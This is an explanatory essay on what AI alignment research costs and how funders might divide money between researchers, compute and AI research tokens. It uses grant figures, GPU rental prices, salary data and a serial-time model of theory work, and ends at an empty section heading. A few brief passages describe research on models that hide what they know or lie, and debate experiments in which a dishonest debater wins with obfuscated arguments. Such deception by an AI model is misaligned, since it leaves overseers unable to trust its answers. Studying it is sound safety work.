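# Researchers or compute: what alignment research costs and where the next dollar should go

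## What alignment research spends money on

AI alignment research studies how to build and deploy AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight and control, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Researchers worry that methods that work on today's models may stop working as models become more capable and act more on their own. Universities, nonprofits, government institutes and AI companies all employ alignment researchers, who need salaries and, in many cases, a great deal of computing time. Some researchers now also pay for AI models to do part of the research.

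### Four kinds of work

Alignment research ranges from pure mathematics to experiments on working models. The Alignment Project, a fund that the Institute launched in 2025, lists open questions in roughly that order in *Our priority research areas*. For budgeting, it helps to distinguish theory, conceptual work, technical governance work and empirical work on models.

Theory means proving results about AI systems or simplified versions of them. A recent example is the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* and the paper behind it, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is about the simplest kind of neural network, made of layers of numbers, each computed from the one before. The researchers wanted to estimate its average output over random inputs. The usual way is sampling,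 which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. Their method instead starts with a statistical summary of the inputs, works out how each layer changes it, and reads off the average at the end, without running the network on any input. For wide networks, this is more efficient than sampling, both in the proofs and in the tests.

Calculating a network's behavior from its structure could help with safety by catching rare failures. If a model does something terrible on one input in a billion, a random sample of a million inputs will miss it 999 times in 1,000, but the calculation might not. So far the method works only for untrained networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares this to part of the base case in a proof by induction.

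Conceptual work means working out what the problem is and what would count as solving it. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ARC progress update* (2025), its researchers settled in 2025 on the new goal of beating random sampling as a way of understanding what a network will output. They found this more concrete than their earlier goals and closer to a practical use. The general algorithm in the 2026 paper was already three years old by then, but the details that made it accurate came later, and the Center credits the change of goal for their discovery. That is the Center's own account and can't be tested, but it is a fair example of what conceptual work can achieve. Restating a goal takes a lot of thinking and almost no computing.

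RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, has a similar ambition for safety as a whole. Its founders have a record of turning vague ideas into exact definitions in cryptography and elsewhere, and they hope to do the same for safety. Conceptual work becomes theory once a definition is precise enough to prove things about.

Technical governance work is technical research that supports rules and oversight. It includes tests of what a model can do, standards, and ways to check whether a company or country is complying with an agreement. In March 2025, the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a $37,000 grant for one such project, according to Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had a benchmark for comparing the virology skills of AI models and people. The grant supported a study of how well human experts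 working as a group would do on it. Without a human score for comparison, a regulator would learn very little from a model's score of, say, 40%.

Other projects of this kind are much larger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a chapter on risk assessment, with sections on evaluating systems, the risk of losing control of them, and secure infrastructure for running the evaluations. Luke Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, lists technology for verifying agreements and more specialized outside auditors among projects that still need founders. Muehlhauser is a managing director at Coefficient Giving, so the list may also hint at what the funder would pay for.

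Empirical work involves running experiments on models. For example, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who lead one of the 60 projects the UK AI Security Institute announced, are testing a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers during training. With today's optimizers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a training run will reach. The behavior of the Stanford method, Energy Conserving Descent, follows a known probability distribution, which could make the outcome easier to predict. The project will test the method at a meaningful scale and examine whether this predictability gives any practical control, such as a way to steer training toward aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. Researchers have to train models to find this out, because mathematics can only suggest an answer.

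### Three kinds of cost

Nearly everything these projects buy falls under people, experiment compute or research tokens.

Spending on people covers pay, benefits, payroll tax, office space and a share of the organization's overhead. Experiment compute is the processor time and paid model access that a team uses to train, run or measure the models it is studying. Spending on research tokens covers running AI models that do research work themselves, such as writing code, searching for proofs or proposing experiments. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and AI companies charge by the number of tokens a model reads and writes.

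The Alignment Project, which made grants of £50,000 to £1 million in 2025, lists computing time and API credits (prepaid access to a company's models) separately from cash. Resolution is a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides planned computing into tokens for partly automated reasoning and graphics processors for small and medium experiments, and rules out large training runs.

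The two kinds of spending are easy to confuse in the accounts because both can appear on the same API invoice. The difference is whether the team is studying the model or using it to do work. If a team asks a commercial model 10,000 questions to see how often it lies, it is paying for experiment compute. If it then has the same model write the program that scores the answers, it is buying research tokens.

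Research tokens get their own budget line because a team buys them like compute but uses them like labor. Suppose a team splits $1 million into $700,000 for people, $100,000 for experiment compute and $200,000 for research tokens. If the team counts tokens as computing, computing takes 30% of the budget, but only 10% pays for experiments. The other 90% pays for people or AI models to do the research. A funder who thought 30% was too much and halved the computing line could unintentionally cut most of the team's AI programming help and leave the experiments untouched.

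It is unclear how much human research labor AI agents can replace, and the answer depends partly on their price. At its launch in 2026, Resolution argued that automated alignment research had become plausible because coding agents had improved rapidly since late 2025 and could run experiments, and because frontier models had begun to make progress in research mathematics, including a disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture. It also argued that research takes judgment about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and that models did not yet have this judgment to the degree the best human researchers do. Resolution wants a great many tokens and has an interest in their being useful, so its concession about judgment is stronger evidence than its case for automation. On that view, money spent on tokens can buy plenty of research labor, but experienced people still need to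 direct it.

### Large costs and limiting costs

The largest item in a budget is not necessarily the one holding the work back. For example, a team of two researchers might spend $600,000 a year, with each researcher costing their employer $285,000 in total and computing costing another $30,000. People take 95% of that budget, but a shortage of computing could still be what limits the team's work.

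Now suppose the researchers want to study a model too big for the memory of any machine they have. They need one large server for a few months, which would cost, say, $20,000. They have already spent their computing budget, and their grant does not let them move money out of salaries, so the work stops. Hiring a third researcher would not restart it. Salaries still cost $47,500 a month, so two weeks of delay cost more than the server would have.

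In this example, people cost more than the server, but the server limits the work. The opposite can happen just as easily. A laboratory that is short of people might spend four-fifths of its budget on processors that sit idle most of the week because only one person there knows which experiment is worth running.

Work is labor-bound when an extra dollar advances it more if spent on researchers than on compute, and compute-bound when the reverse is true. The distinction depends on the effect of the next dollar, not on how earlier dollars were spent. The two-person team is compute-bound by this definition, even though 95% of its budget goes to salaries. Economists have a formal treatment of the same idea, based on how easily one input can replace another.

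The project will not stay compute-bound. Once the server arrives, a second one may not help the team, and the next dollar may well be better spent on a programmer. So a term like "compute-bound" describes a project at a particular time and size. Someone who calls a whole field compute-bound is claiming that most of its projects are compute-bound now, and that claim needs evidence about those projects.

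The definitions also assume that money can buy whatever a team lacks, which is sometimes untrue. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that some alignment research depends on frontier models and significant compute, and that independent researchers often find such work hard to pursue. More money would fix the compute shortage, but a well-funded team could still lack access to the models. Resolution expects that developers may refuse to share their newest models with outside groups that have not invested heavily in security.

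### How much money there is

Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety work in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In 2025 one funder, Coefficient Giving, gave over $400 million, and it planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, and supplied the 2025 figure privately. But the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of who gives what, also reaches $400 million by adding up Coefficient's public grants. The bulletin puts the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, at about $350 million for 2026.

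Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2025 is lower than $400 million. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, with over $1 billion on track for 2026, including $352 million committed in August 2026 alone. These totals cover technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field). The $400 million may include other things, such as policy work, though neither source explains the difference. Alignment research gets only part of any of these totals.

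Staffing is a small cost for Coefficient Giving, but the funder names staff time as the main thing that keeps it from doing more. The *AI safety funder bulletin* counts 70 staff on its AI safety work. If each cost $285,000, like the hypothetical researchers above, together they would cost about $20 million, or 2% of the $1 billion they give away. Yet Muehlhauser estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that with one fewer hire the money would usually go unspent for another year.

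That estimate comes from a recruiting post, and some readers disputed it. One commenter named five organizations that they thought could put an extra $10 million to good use straight away, without a long investigation. Muehlhauser replied that a group can have good uses for more money and still fall below the return Coefficient requires, and that finding founders for new projects takes far more staff time than answering applications. Both may be right, because the limit depends partly on the standard the work has to meet. Staff time is scarce for a funder that insists on detailed investigation and wants to start new organizations, while a funder with a lower bar could make grants faster.

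Growth in funding has made the split between people and compute a practical question for researchers. When the whole field ran on $9 million a year, there was little to split. Coefficient Giving is now encouraging the groups it funds to consider both larger compute budgets and higher salaries, and each group has to decide how much to spend on each. Under Resolution's contract, $108 million of its $160 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on a combination of hiring success and compute needs. That $52 million could go to processors and tokens, or it could pay for about 180 researcher-years at $285,000 per researcher per year. That is more than two years' work for a staff of 80, the upper end of what Resolution hopes to have two years after its launch.

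Hiring that many people may be harder than paying them. Resolution lists a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams as one of the bottlenecks in spending the new money, and acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people as everyone else. A larger salary budget can then move a researcher from one nonprofit to another, with little gain to the field unless the researcher is more useful in the new job.

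## How to add up the cost of a research project

A team's accounts record what it paid, which can be very different from what its research cost. A university group may use a computing cluster for free, and a company may pay the engineers who keep an experiment running from another department's budget. To compare projects, or to decide how to spend the next dollar, someone has to list everything the work used and put a sensible price on each item.

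Suppose researchers at a nonprofit spend a year giving openly available models extra training to see whether the models learn to hide what they know. The project's quantities are made up, but the prices are close to those of late 2026.

### The procedure

The first cost to add up is people's time. For each person, this is the fraction of the year they spent on the project multiplied by their loaded cost, the full amount they cost their employer in a year. Salary alone is too low. A nonprofit that pays a researcher $180,000 might spend another $36,000 on payroll tax and benefits and $34,000 on office space and overhead, for a loaded cost of $250,000. This project has two full-time researchers and one half-time researcher, so it uses two and a half years of research time.

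The next cost is processor time, usually measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor, and the project uses 20,000 of them. Every hour is priced at the market rate, even if the team owns the machine or a donor lends it, because another team could have used that hour or the owner could have rented it out. The rate comes from a market index. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes one kind, which combines surveys of contract prices with a weighted average of rental prices from large clouds, smaller specialist clouds, marketplaces and aggregators. At $2.74 an hour, a market price from October 2026, the project's processor time costs $54,800.

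The next cost is paid access to commercial models. The team's bill from an AI company is $19,200 for the year, which has to be split between experiment compute and research tokens. The team spent $10,200 questioning the company's model as one of the subjects of the study, which is experiment compute. The other $9,000 went on a coding assistant, which counts as research tokens. The easiest way to keep the two apart is to open separate accounts with the provider at the start, because by the end of the year nobody will remember what the earlier queries were for.

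Some uses are harder to sort. A model that grades the studied models' answers is a measuring instrument, so its cost belongs under experiment compute. If the team runs an open model on its own processors as a coding assistant, those GPU-hours belong under research tokens, even though the team gets no invoice for them.

The 20,000 GPU-hours must include failed and exploratory runs. Only 4,000 went into the runs that the team published. Another 12,000 went into testing settings and smaller models, and 4,000 were lost to crashed jobs and machines that sat idle during debugging. At three large companies, final training runs also took only a small share of the money spent on research and development compute, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Research leaves processors idle more often than a final run does, because of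 failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. A rented processor costs the same whether it is busy or not, so the estimate should use hours billed.

The last step is to share out the time of engineers and managers. If one engineer looks after the machines for several teams, each team can take a share of that engineer's time in proportion to its GPU-hours. It makes more sense to divide a manager's time by headcount. In this example, that adds 0.3 of an engineer's year and 0.2 of a manager's, which brings the project to three years of staff time. Organizations that already include managers in overhead should not add them again.

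If each person costs $250,000, the project spends $750,000 on people, $65,000 on experiment compute and $9,000 on research tokens, for a total of $824,000. The cost share of experiment compute (its fraction of the total) is 8%.

### What a GPU-hour costs

Most price comparisons use the H100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2022. People still use it to run models and to train small and medium ones.

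The H100 has become more expensive to rent, although chips normally get cheaper as they age. One-year rental contracts rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. A team that budgeted $34,000 for 20,000 hours at the October price could have bought only about 14,500 hours in March. Prices also change from month to month. On the trading platform Ornn, the price of an H100-hour rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to September 7, 2026, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The likely cause was a shortage of Nvidia's newer chips, which led buyers to return to the H100.

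By mid-October, an index of H100 rental transactions at neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI processors) stood at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price that week was $3.53, across 36 listings from 34 providers. Discounts and longer commitments may explain some of the gap.

Renting at short notice can cost much more. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 on October 1, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. Amazon sells prepaid blocks of time on eight-processor servers at $5.97 per H100-hour, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, last updated October 2026). Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026) lists on-demand prices of up to about $12.29, for eight-processor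 servers at the largest cloud companies. Akash, which published that page, sells GPU time for less, so it has a reason to mention expensive rivals.

For the example project, the choice of price changes the processor bill by a factor of five:

| Type of rental | Source | Price per H100-hour | Cost of 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, March 2026 | SemiAnalysis | $2.35 | $47,000 |
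| Neocloud transactions, October 2026 | EconoTimes | $2.74 | $54,800 |
| Median advertised price, October 2026 | EconoTimes | $3.53 | $70,600 |
| Nebius on demand, from October 2026 | TMTPost | $4.50 | $90,000 |
| Amazon prepaid blocks, October 2026 | IntuitionLabs | $5.97 | $119,400 |
| Most expensive on-demand servers, 2026 | Narahari | $12.29 | $245,800 |

The right price depends on how the team works. A group that keeps its processors busy all year can sign a contract and pay a price near the top of the table. A group that needs 64 processors for the two weeks before a deadline will probably pay an on-demand price. For donated or owned machines, $2.74 is a fair rate because it reflects what buyers paid. Someone budgeting for next year would be safer with $3.53 or more, given how prices have moved.

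Newer chips cost several times as much to rent as an H100. In late November the implied rental price was $9.52 an hour for Nvidia's B200 and $10.85 for its B300, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A B200 at that price saves money over an H100 at $2.74 only if it finishes the same job more than about three and a half times as fast.

### What a researcher costs

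Researchers' pay varies far more than processor prices. The rough estimates in Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) range from about $50,000 a year for a postdoc (a researcher on a short contract after a doctorate) to over $30 million for the most sought-after researchers at leading AI companies. Most of their colleagues earn around a million dollars a year.

The postdoc estimate uses data from the US National Science Foundation, and the estimate for ordinary company researchers uses data from Levels.fyi, a site that collects pay figures. The estimate for star researchers relies on news reports and is probably the weakest. A reported pay package can be a poor guide to what a year of someone's work costs. For example, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that one researcher left Meta in September 2026 after one year, having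 joined on a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion.

These estimates cover only pay, so a costing has to add benefits and overhead. If those add 60% to a postdoc's $50,000 at a university, the loaded cost is $80,000. Epoch AI has no figure for nonprofits, and the $250,000 in the example is an assumption, as was the $285,000 in the earlier examples. At the same ratio of salary to loaded cost as in the $250,000 example, $285,000 would mean a salary of about $205,000.

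We have a firmer number for AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is preparing to sell shares to the public and filed new accounts with the US securities regulator on November 2, 2026. It spent about $1.7 billion on employees in the third quarter, which Kabir calculates as $106,920 per employee per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year. That is an average over about 5,300 staff, most of whom may not be researchers, so $1.5 million is a reasonable guess for the loaded cost of a researcher.

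About $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion was stock, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026). The rest, which covers salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll tax, comes to roughly $450,000 per employee per year. An estimate of the full cost of the work should include the stock, because employees would presumably want more cash without it, but an estimate of how much cash the company needs should leave it out.

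*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic also recorded a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations in the same quarter. The charge is larger than the employee bill, so the bill can't include it. Counting it as a cost of employing people would more than double the average.

### One project at three employers

Suppose a university, a nonprofit and an AI company each run the example project. Each uses three years of staff time, the same 20,000 GPU-hours and the same paid models.

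| | University | Nonprofit | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded cost per person | $80,000 | $250,000 | $1,500,000 |
| People, three years in all | $240,000 | $750,000 | $4,500,000 |
| Experiment compute | $65,000 | $65,000 | $65,000 |
| Research tokens | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Total | $314,000 | $824,000 | $4,574,000 |
| Compute as a share of the total | 21% | 8% | 1.4% |

The experiment needs the same amount of compute in all three columns. Compute's share of the cost is 15 times as large at the university as at the company only because the university pays its staff less. If the company left out stock and counted $450,000 per person, compute's share would rise from 1.4% to about 4.5% with no change in the compute used.

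All three projects use about 6,700 GPU-hours per year of staff time. This measure leaves out pay, so it would change only if the work did. The bottom row does depend on pay, and a funder who saw only that row might wrongly think that the university does compute-heavy research and the company does not.

The company's team also costs nearly 19 times as much, but this doesn't show that it is nearly 19 times as good. Epoch AI argues that small differences in ability can produce very large differences in pay when one person's work reaches a huge market and several good people cannot replace one excellent one. Suppose a company can run only ten large experiments at a time. An excellent researcher learns something from three of them, and a very good one learns something from two. Hiring more very good researchers may only produce the same two insights again, so the company will pay a great deal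 for the person who finds the third. The argument is hard to test because, as Epoch AI concedes, it knows of no good way to measure researcher quality.

### Common errors

Teams often count free cloud credits as costing nothing. If a cloud company had donated the nonprofit's processor time and the team left out its value, the recorded cost of experiment compute would fall from $65,000 to $10,200, or 1.3% of the total, and the project would seem to need little compute. A team that used that figure to budget a repeat of the work would be $54,800 short once the credits ran out.

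Counting donated credits at face value can overstate a project's cost. At Amazon's $5.97 an hour, $50,000 of credit buys about 8,400 H100-hours. The same hours would cost about $23,000 elsewhere at $2.74 an hour. Unless the team needs something that only Amazon offers, $23,000 is the better estimate of the credits' value. So it is safest to record the hours first and price them afterwards.

Another common error is to count only the final run. The 4,000 GPU-hours behind the published results cost $10,960, a fifth of what the project spent on processors. A second team that budgeted only that amount would run out of money while still trying out settings. It might avoid some of that exploration, but only if the first team wrote down its mistakes.

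Buying machines causes a different problem, because the team pays once for something it uses for years. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) gives a price of $25,000 to $35,000 for an H100 in July 2026, excluding the server. Suppose the nonprofit buys eight at $30,000 each and charges all $240,000 to its first project. Compute then appears to be 25% of that project's total cost instead of 8%, and the next project to use the processors appears to get them for free.

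Pricing both projects at the market rate per hour solves this. The rate already has to cover the chip, server, electricity, building and the owner's profit, so adding the electricity bill would count electricity twice.

Whether buying the processors was a good idea is a separate question. Eight processors provide about 70,000 hours in a year, and this project used 20,000. At a rental price of $2.74 an hour, an owner recovers the price of a $30,000 chip after about 11,000 hours, which is 15 months of constant use, and longer once the server and power are included. If no other team uses the spare 50,000 hours, their cost belongs to the organization rather than to this experiment.

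### When compute costs as much as a researcher

Dividing a researcher's loaded cost by the price of a GPU-hour gives the break-even point, where the two cost the same. At $250,000 a year and a round $2.50 an hour:

$250,000 ÷ $2.50 = 100,000 GPU-hours

A year has 8,760 hours, so this is about 11 processors running day and night for a year. At October's price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, the total falls to about 91,000 GPU-hours, or just over 10 processors. At the Nebius on-demand price of $4.50, it falls to about 6 processors.

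The example project had three staff and used 20,000 GPU-hours, equal to 2.3 processors running all year. It would have to run about 31 processors all year for compute to cost as much as staff. At the same H100 price of $2.74 an hour, the two costs would be equal at a little over 3 processors per postdoc at a university and about 62 per researcher at an AI company. For a star researcher paid $30 million a year, the number is about 1,250.

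The same calculation works for a single hour. A researcher who works 2,000 hours a year costs about $40 an hour at the university, $125 at the nonprofit and $750 at the company. These amounts buy about 15, 46 and 274 GPU-hours. Suppose a researcher could either spend an hour working out which settings to try or use an extra 100 GPU-hours, at a cost of $274, to try them all. Trying them all is cheaper for the company but more expensive for the university and the nonprofit.

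The three employers would probably run the project differently. Where researchers cost more, teams have a reason to use more compute per person, which would narrow the gap between 21% and 1.4%. How far it narrows depends on how much of the researcher's work extra runs can replace.

Break-even only compares costs, and the larger cost is not necessarily the one limiting the work.

### Whole AI companies

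For AI companies as a whole, the proportions are reversed. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026), almost three times its personnel expenses of $3.152 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*, 2026).

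The gap widened in the third quarter. *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (Makhana Mornings, 2026), from a small business site that drew on the November filing, reports that compute and infrastructure took 58% of revenue. Revenue was $16.956 billion, so they cost about $9.8 billion, nearly six times the $1.7 billion for employees. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts total operating expenses at $17.5 billion, so compute made up about 56% of them and employees about 10%.

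Some of the increase came from higher prices. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. Small teams also pay extra for processors at short notice. The filing also lists about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. These cover many years of future use, so comparing them with one year's payroll would repeat the mistake of charging a machine to its first project.

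A large part of this compute is used to serve customers rather than for research. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* and the data behind it estimate that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers. Epoch AI puts staff at $2.9 billion, but that is exactly what remains of the $9.7 billion total after subtracting compute, so it probably includes other costs.

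The estimates for Anthropic rely on press reports, but two Chinese companies, Minimax and Z.ai, had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. Minimax spent $142 million on research and development compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on research and development compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of that year. At all three companies, research compute alone cost more than staff.

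These ratios are a poor guide to an alignment team's budget, even at the same company. Research and development compute includes training the company's main models, and most alignment projects train nothing of that size. But Bryan Catanzaro, who runs applied deep learning research at Nvidia, said that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees," as TechSpot reported. Nvidia sells the processors, though, and few other teams can get them so easily. At $1.5 million per person a year and $2.74 per H100-hour, a ten-person alignment team would have to run about 625 H100s all year to spend as much on compute as on people.

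## Theory and conceptual work

Theory and conceptual work have always needed far less computing than experiments. In 2024, one of the best-known theory groups spent more than three times as much on rent as on all information technology, and spent most of the rest of its budget on people. That began to change in 2026, when AI models became good enough at mathematics that theorists wanted many tokens for their research.

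### A year of a theorist's time

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley works on predicting what a neural network will do from its internal structure. It has a reputation for more abstract research than most AI safety groups, according to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), an account of a two-week visit. ARC asks applicants for a strong background in a subject such as mathematics, physics or computer science, according to its jobs page. Experience with machine learning experiments is welcome but optional. A few projects involve some programming, such as implementing a proposed algorithm to test it, according to *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, a page by MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with mentors.

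Theorists also spend a lot of time stuck, which uses no compute. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described getting stuck in MIRI (2019), a fundraising post from when the institute was mainly a theory group. Researchers would run into a difficulty, stare at it for hours, and then realize they had been thinking about something the wrong way.

ARC's tax filing for 2024 makes it possible to estimate what such a year costs. Four people with the title of researcher earned between $141,000 and $246,000, or about $200,000 on average, according to Siviq, a site that republishes the filings of American nonprofits. The filing also lists what ARC spent on rent, software and so on. Sharing those costs out in proportion to pay gives this budget for one theorist:

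| Item | Cost for one year |
|---|---|
| Pay | $200,000 |
| Payroll tax and benefits | $20,600 |
| Rent | $28,500 |
| Legal and accounting fees | $9,400 |
| Information technology | $8,000 |
| Office expenses | $2,200 |
| Travel | $1,400 |
| Total | $270,100 |

The true loaded cost is somewhat higher, because the table leaves out contractors and operations staff pay. Any computing that ARC bought is probably in the $8,000 for information technology, along with ordinary software and technical support. At $2.74 an hour, the whole $8,000 would rent one H100 for about four months.

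### What theory groups have spent

Even $8,000 is probably too high an estimate for a theorist, because for part of 2024 ARC also had a team running evaluations, which are tests of what AI models can do. That team started in 2022, accounted for most of ARC's spending in 2023, and left in May 2024 to become a separate nonprofit, METR. ARC's accounts show the team's growth and departure. The 2022 figures come from Intellispect, another site that republishes filings, and the later ones from Siviq. All exclude grants and prizes that ARC paid to others.

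| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $1.16 million | $6.27 million | $4.50 million |
| Pay, benefits and payroll tax | $0.72 million | $3.48 million | $3.06 million |
| Contractors and other outside services | $0.29 million | $1.55 million | $0.65 million |
| Information technology | $0.02 million | $0.64 million | $0.11 million |
| Information technology as a share of the total | 1.9% | 10.2% | 2.5% |

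Between 2023 and 2024, spending on information technology fell by 83%, while total spending fell by 28%. This is probably because the evaluations team had been using most of the computing.

None of the three filings separates compute from other technology, so compute's share of theory spending can only be estimated. In 2024, ARC spent $1.88 million on its theory program and $87,860 on information technology across all its programs. Even if all of that technology spending had bought compute for the theorists, compute would have been less than 5% of the cost of theory. The theorists ran some experiments that year and published a paper on estimating the probability of rare outputs from language models.

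Donated computing could change this estimate. ARC's audited accounts for 2024 include $455,279 of expenses that do not appear on its tax form. American tax forms leave out donated services, so some of that amount could be processor time, but it could just as well be legal advice. If all of it were computing for theory, which is unlikely, compute's share would rise to 23%.

Unpaid work distorts the accounts in the other direction. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, worked there 60 hours a week without pay in 2022, when ARC paid another researcher $365,792. Valuing Christiano's work at the same rate would add almost a third to ARC's total spending that year, all of it in staff costs.

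A lack of money probably did not limit ARC's computing. It ended 2024 with about $3.2 million in cash, 28 times what it spent on information technology that year. It needed reserves to pay salaries, but it could have doubled its computing without much trouble if its theorists had wanted more.

When MIRI was a theory group, it too spent the vast majority of its budget on salaries. In late 2019 it expected to spend $6.8 million the following year on a research team of 20 and their support staff. A year earlier, MIRI (2018) had found that nearly all the uncertainty in its budget forecast came from the number of researchers it would hire. A group that ran large experiments would also have had to account for the price of processors. MIRI forecast spending of $4.4 million to $5.5 million for 2019 and spent about $6 million.

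MIRI is now a poor guide to the cost of theory because most of its work is on governance and communications. MIRI (2025) projected $2.3 million for research in 2026, with $2.1 million for people and $0.2 million for "programs." It gave no separate figure for compute.

Forethought, a nonprofit that does conceptual research on the transition to superintelligent AI, also wanted money for staff. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked for $3.9 million. Forethought had strong applicants but worried that a lack of funds would force it to hire fewer of them than it thought best. In the terms used earlier, it considered itself labor-bound and expected more money to fix the problem.

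### The serial-time argument

Even if theory costs little besides salaries, some theorists doubt that funding twice as many researchers would produce results in half the time. They argue that the hardest parts of alignment need serial time, meaning years of thought by one person or a small group in which each step depends on the one before. Ten people can check ten cases at once, but they can't divide up an insight the same way, because nobody knows what the second half of an idea is about until someone has the first half.

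The argument has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a problem needs S years of serial thought and P person-years of work that a team can divide up. With n researchers, the time to finish is:

T = S + P ÷ n

Suppose S is 4 years, P is 20 person-years, and each researcher costs $270,000 a year for as long as the problem lasts.

| Researchers | Years to finish | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | $6.5 million |
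| 5 | 8 | $10.8 million |
| 10 | 6 | $16.2 million |
| 20 | 5 | $27.0 million |
| 40 | 4.5 | $48.6 million |

Going from one researcher to five saves 16 years for $4.3 million, but going from 10 to 20 saves only one year for $10.8 million. The work takes at least four years, however many researchers there are. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a program will run on more processors.

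The formula is sound, but the argument depends on S being large, and S is very hard to measure. MIRI's experience is some evidence that S is large. By late 2019 the institute had doubled its research team in two years, yet Soares reported that progress that year had been slower than expected. The results were less exciting than Soares had hoped, and a disappointing amount of time had gone into clearing up confusions. Soares also warned that years can pass between sizable results in this kind of research. By about 2022, technical research was no longer MIRI's main focus.

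However, nobody knows how the smaller team would have done. New researchers take time to become useful, and MIRI may have been working on the wrong problems, in which case neither more people nor more time would have helped much. MIRI still thought more staff would speed up its work, but it was asking donors to pay for them, so I would give more weight to its admission that progress was slow.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), by contrast, may have benefited from adding people. Its spending on theory doubled between 2023 and 2024, when it hired three full-time researchers and hosted about eight visitors. According to a researcher's post on its blog, ARC made conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 at the fastest pace since at least 2022. But ARC also changed its goal that year, and a small team might have found the same goal.

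Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, told 80,000 Hours about a project that made both quick and slow progress. Beth Barnes ran experiments at OpenAI in which two people debated the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who didn't know it. The researchers hoped that the honest debater would win under the right rules. If so, people might be able to use debates between AI models to supervise models that know more than the people do. Barnes and colleagues found and fixed flaws in the rules in quick rounds, until they found one they couldn't fix. A dishonest debater could give an argument so long and complicated that neither side knew where the mistake was, and the honest debater could only say that there must be one somewhere.

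The problem of obfuscated arguments still has no good solution, and Irving did not fully understand it until a couple of years ago. More staff could probably have sped up the early rounds, but it is much less clear that they would have solved this last problem.

The formula also assumes that the researchers know which problem they are solving. Often they are still searching for the right definition, in which case adding people can help even if each has to think alone. Suppose a researcher has a 5% chance each year of finding the definition. One researcher would need 20 years on average. Ten researchers trying different approaches would have a 40% chance each year and need about two and a half years on average. If they all read the same papers and tried the same approach, adding the other nine researchers would help very little.

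Irving is fairly hopeful that S is small for at least some problems. Few people have worked on alignment theory, so there may be useful definitions that need only shallow mathematics and that nobody has looked for. As an example, Irving suggests that finding a good mathematical model of an AI that reasons quickly using many rules of thumb might take six months or a year. If alignment needs decades of deep theory, Irving expects the theory to come far too late. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, makes a similar case from the history of cryptography, where foundations sometimes advanced quickly once the right people worked on the right questions. That is true of cryptography, but RESI chose its example from a field that succeeded.

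The serial-time argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that doubling one team will halve the time it needs, but a much weaker reason to stop funding new theorists who try different approaches.

### Resolution's $160 million

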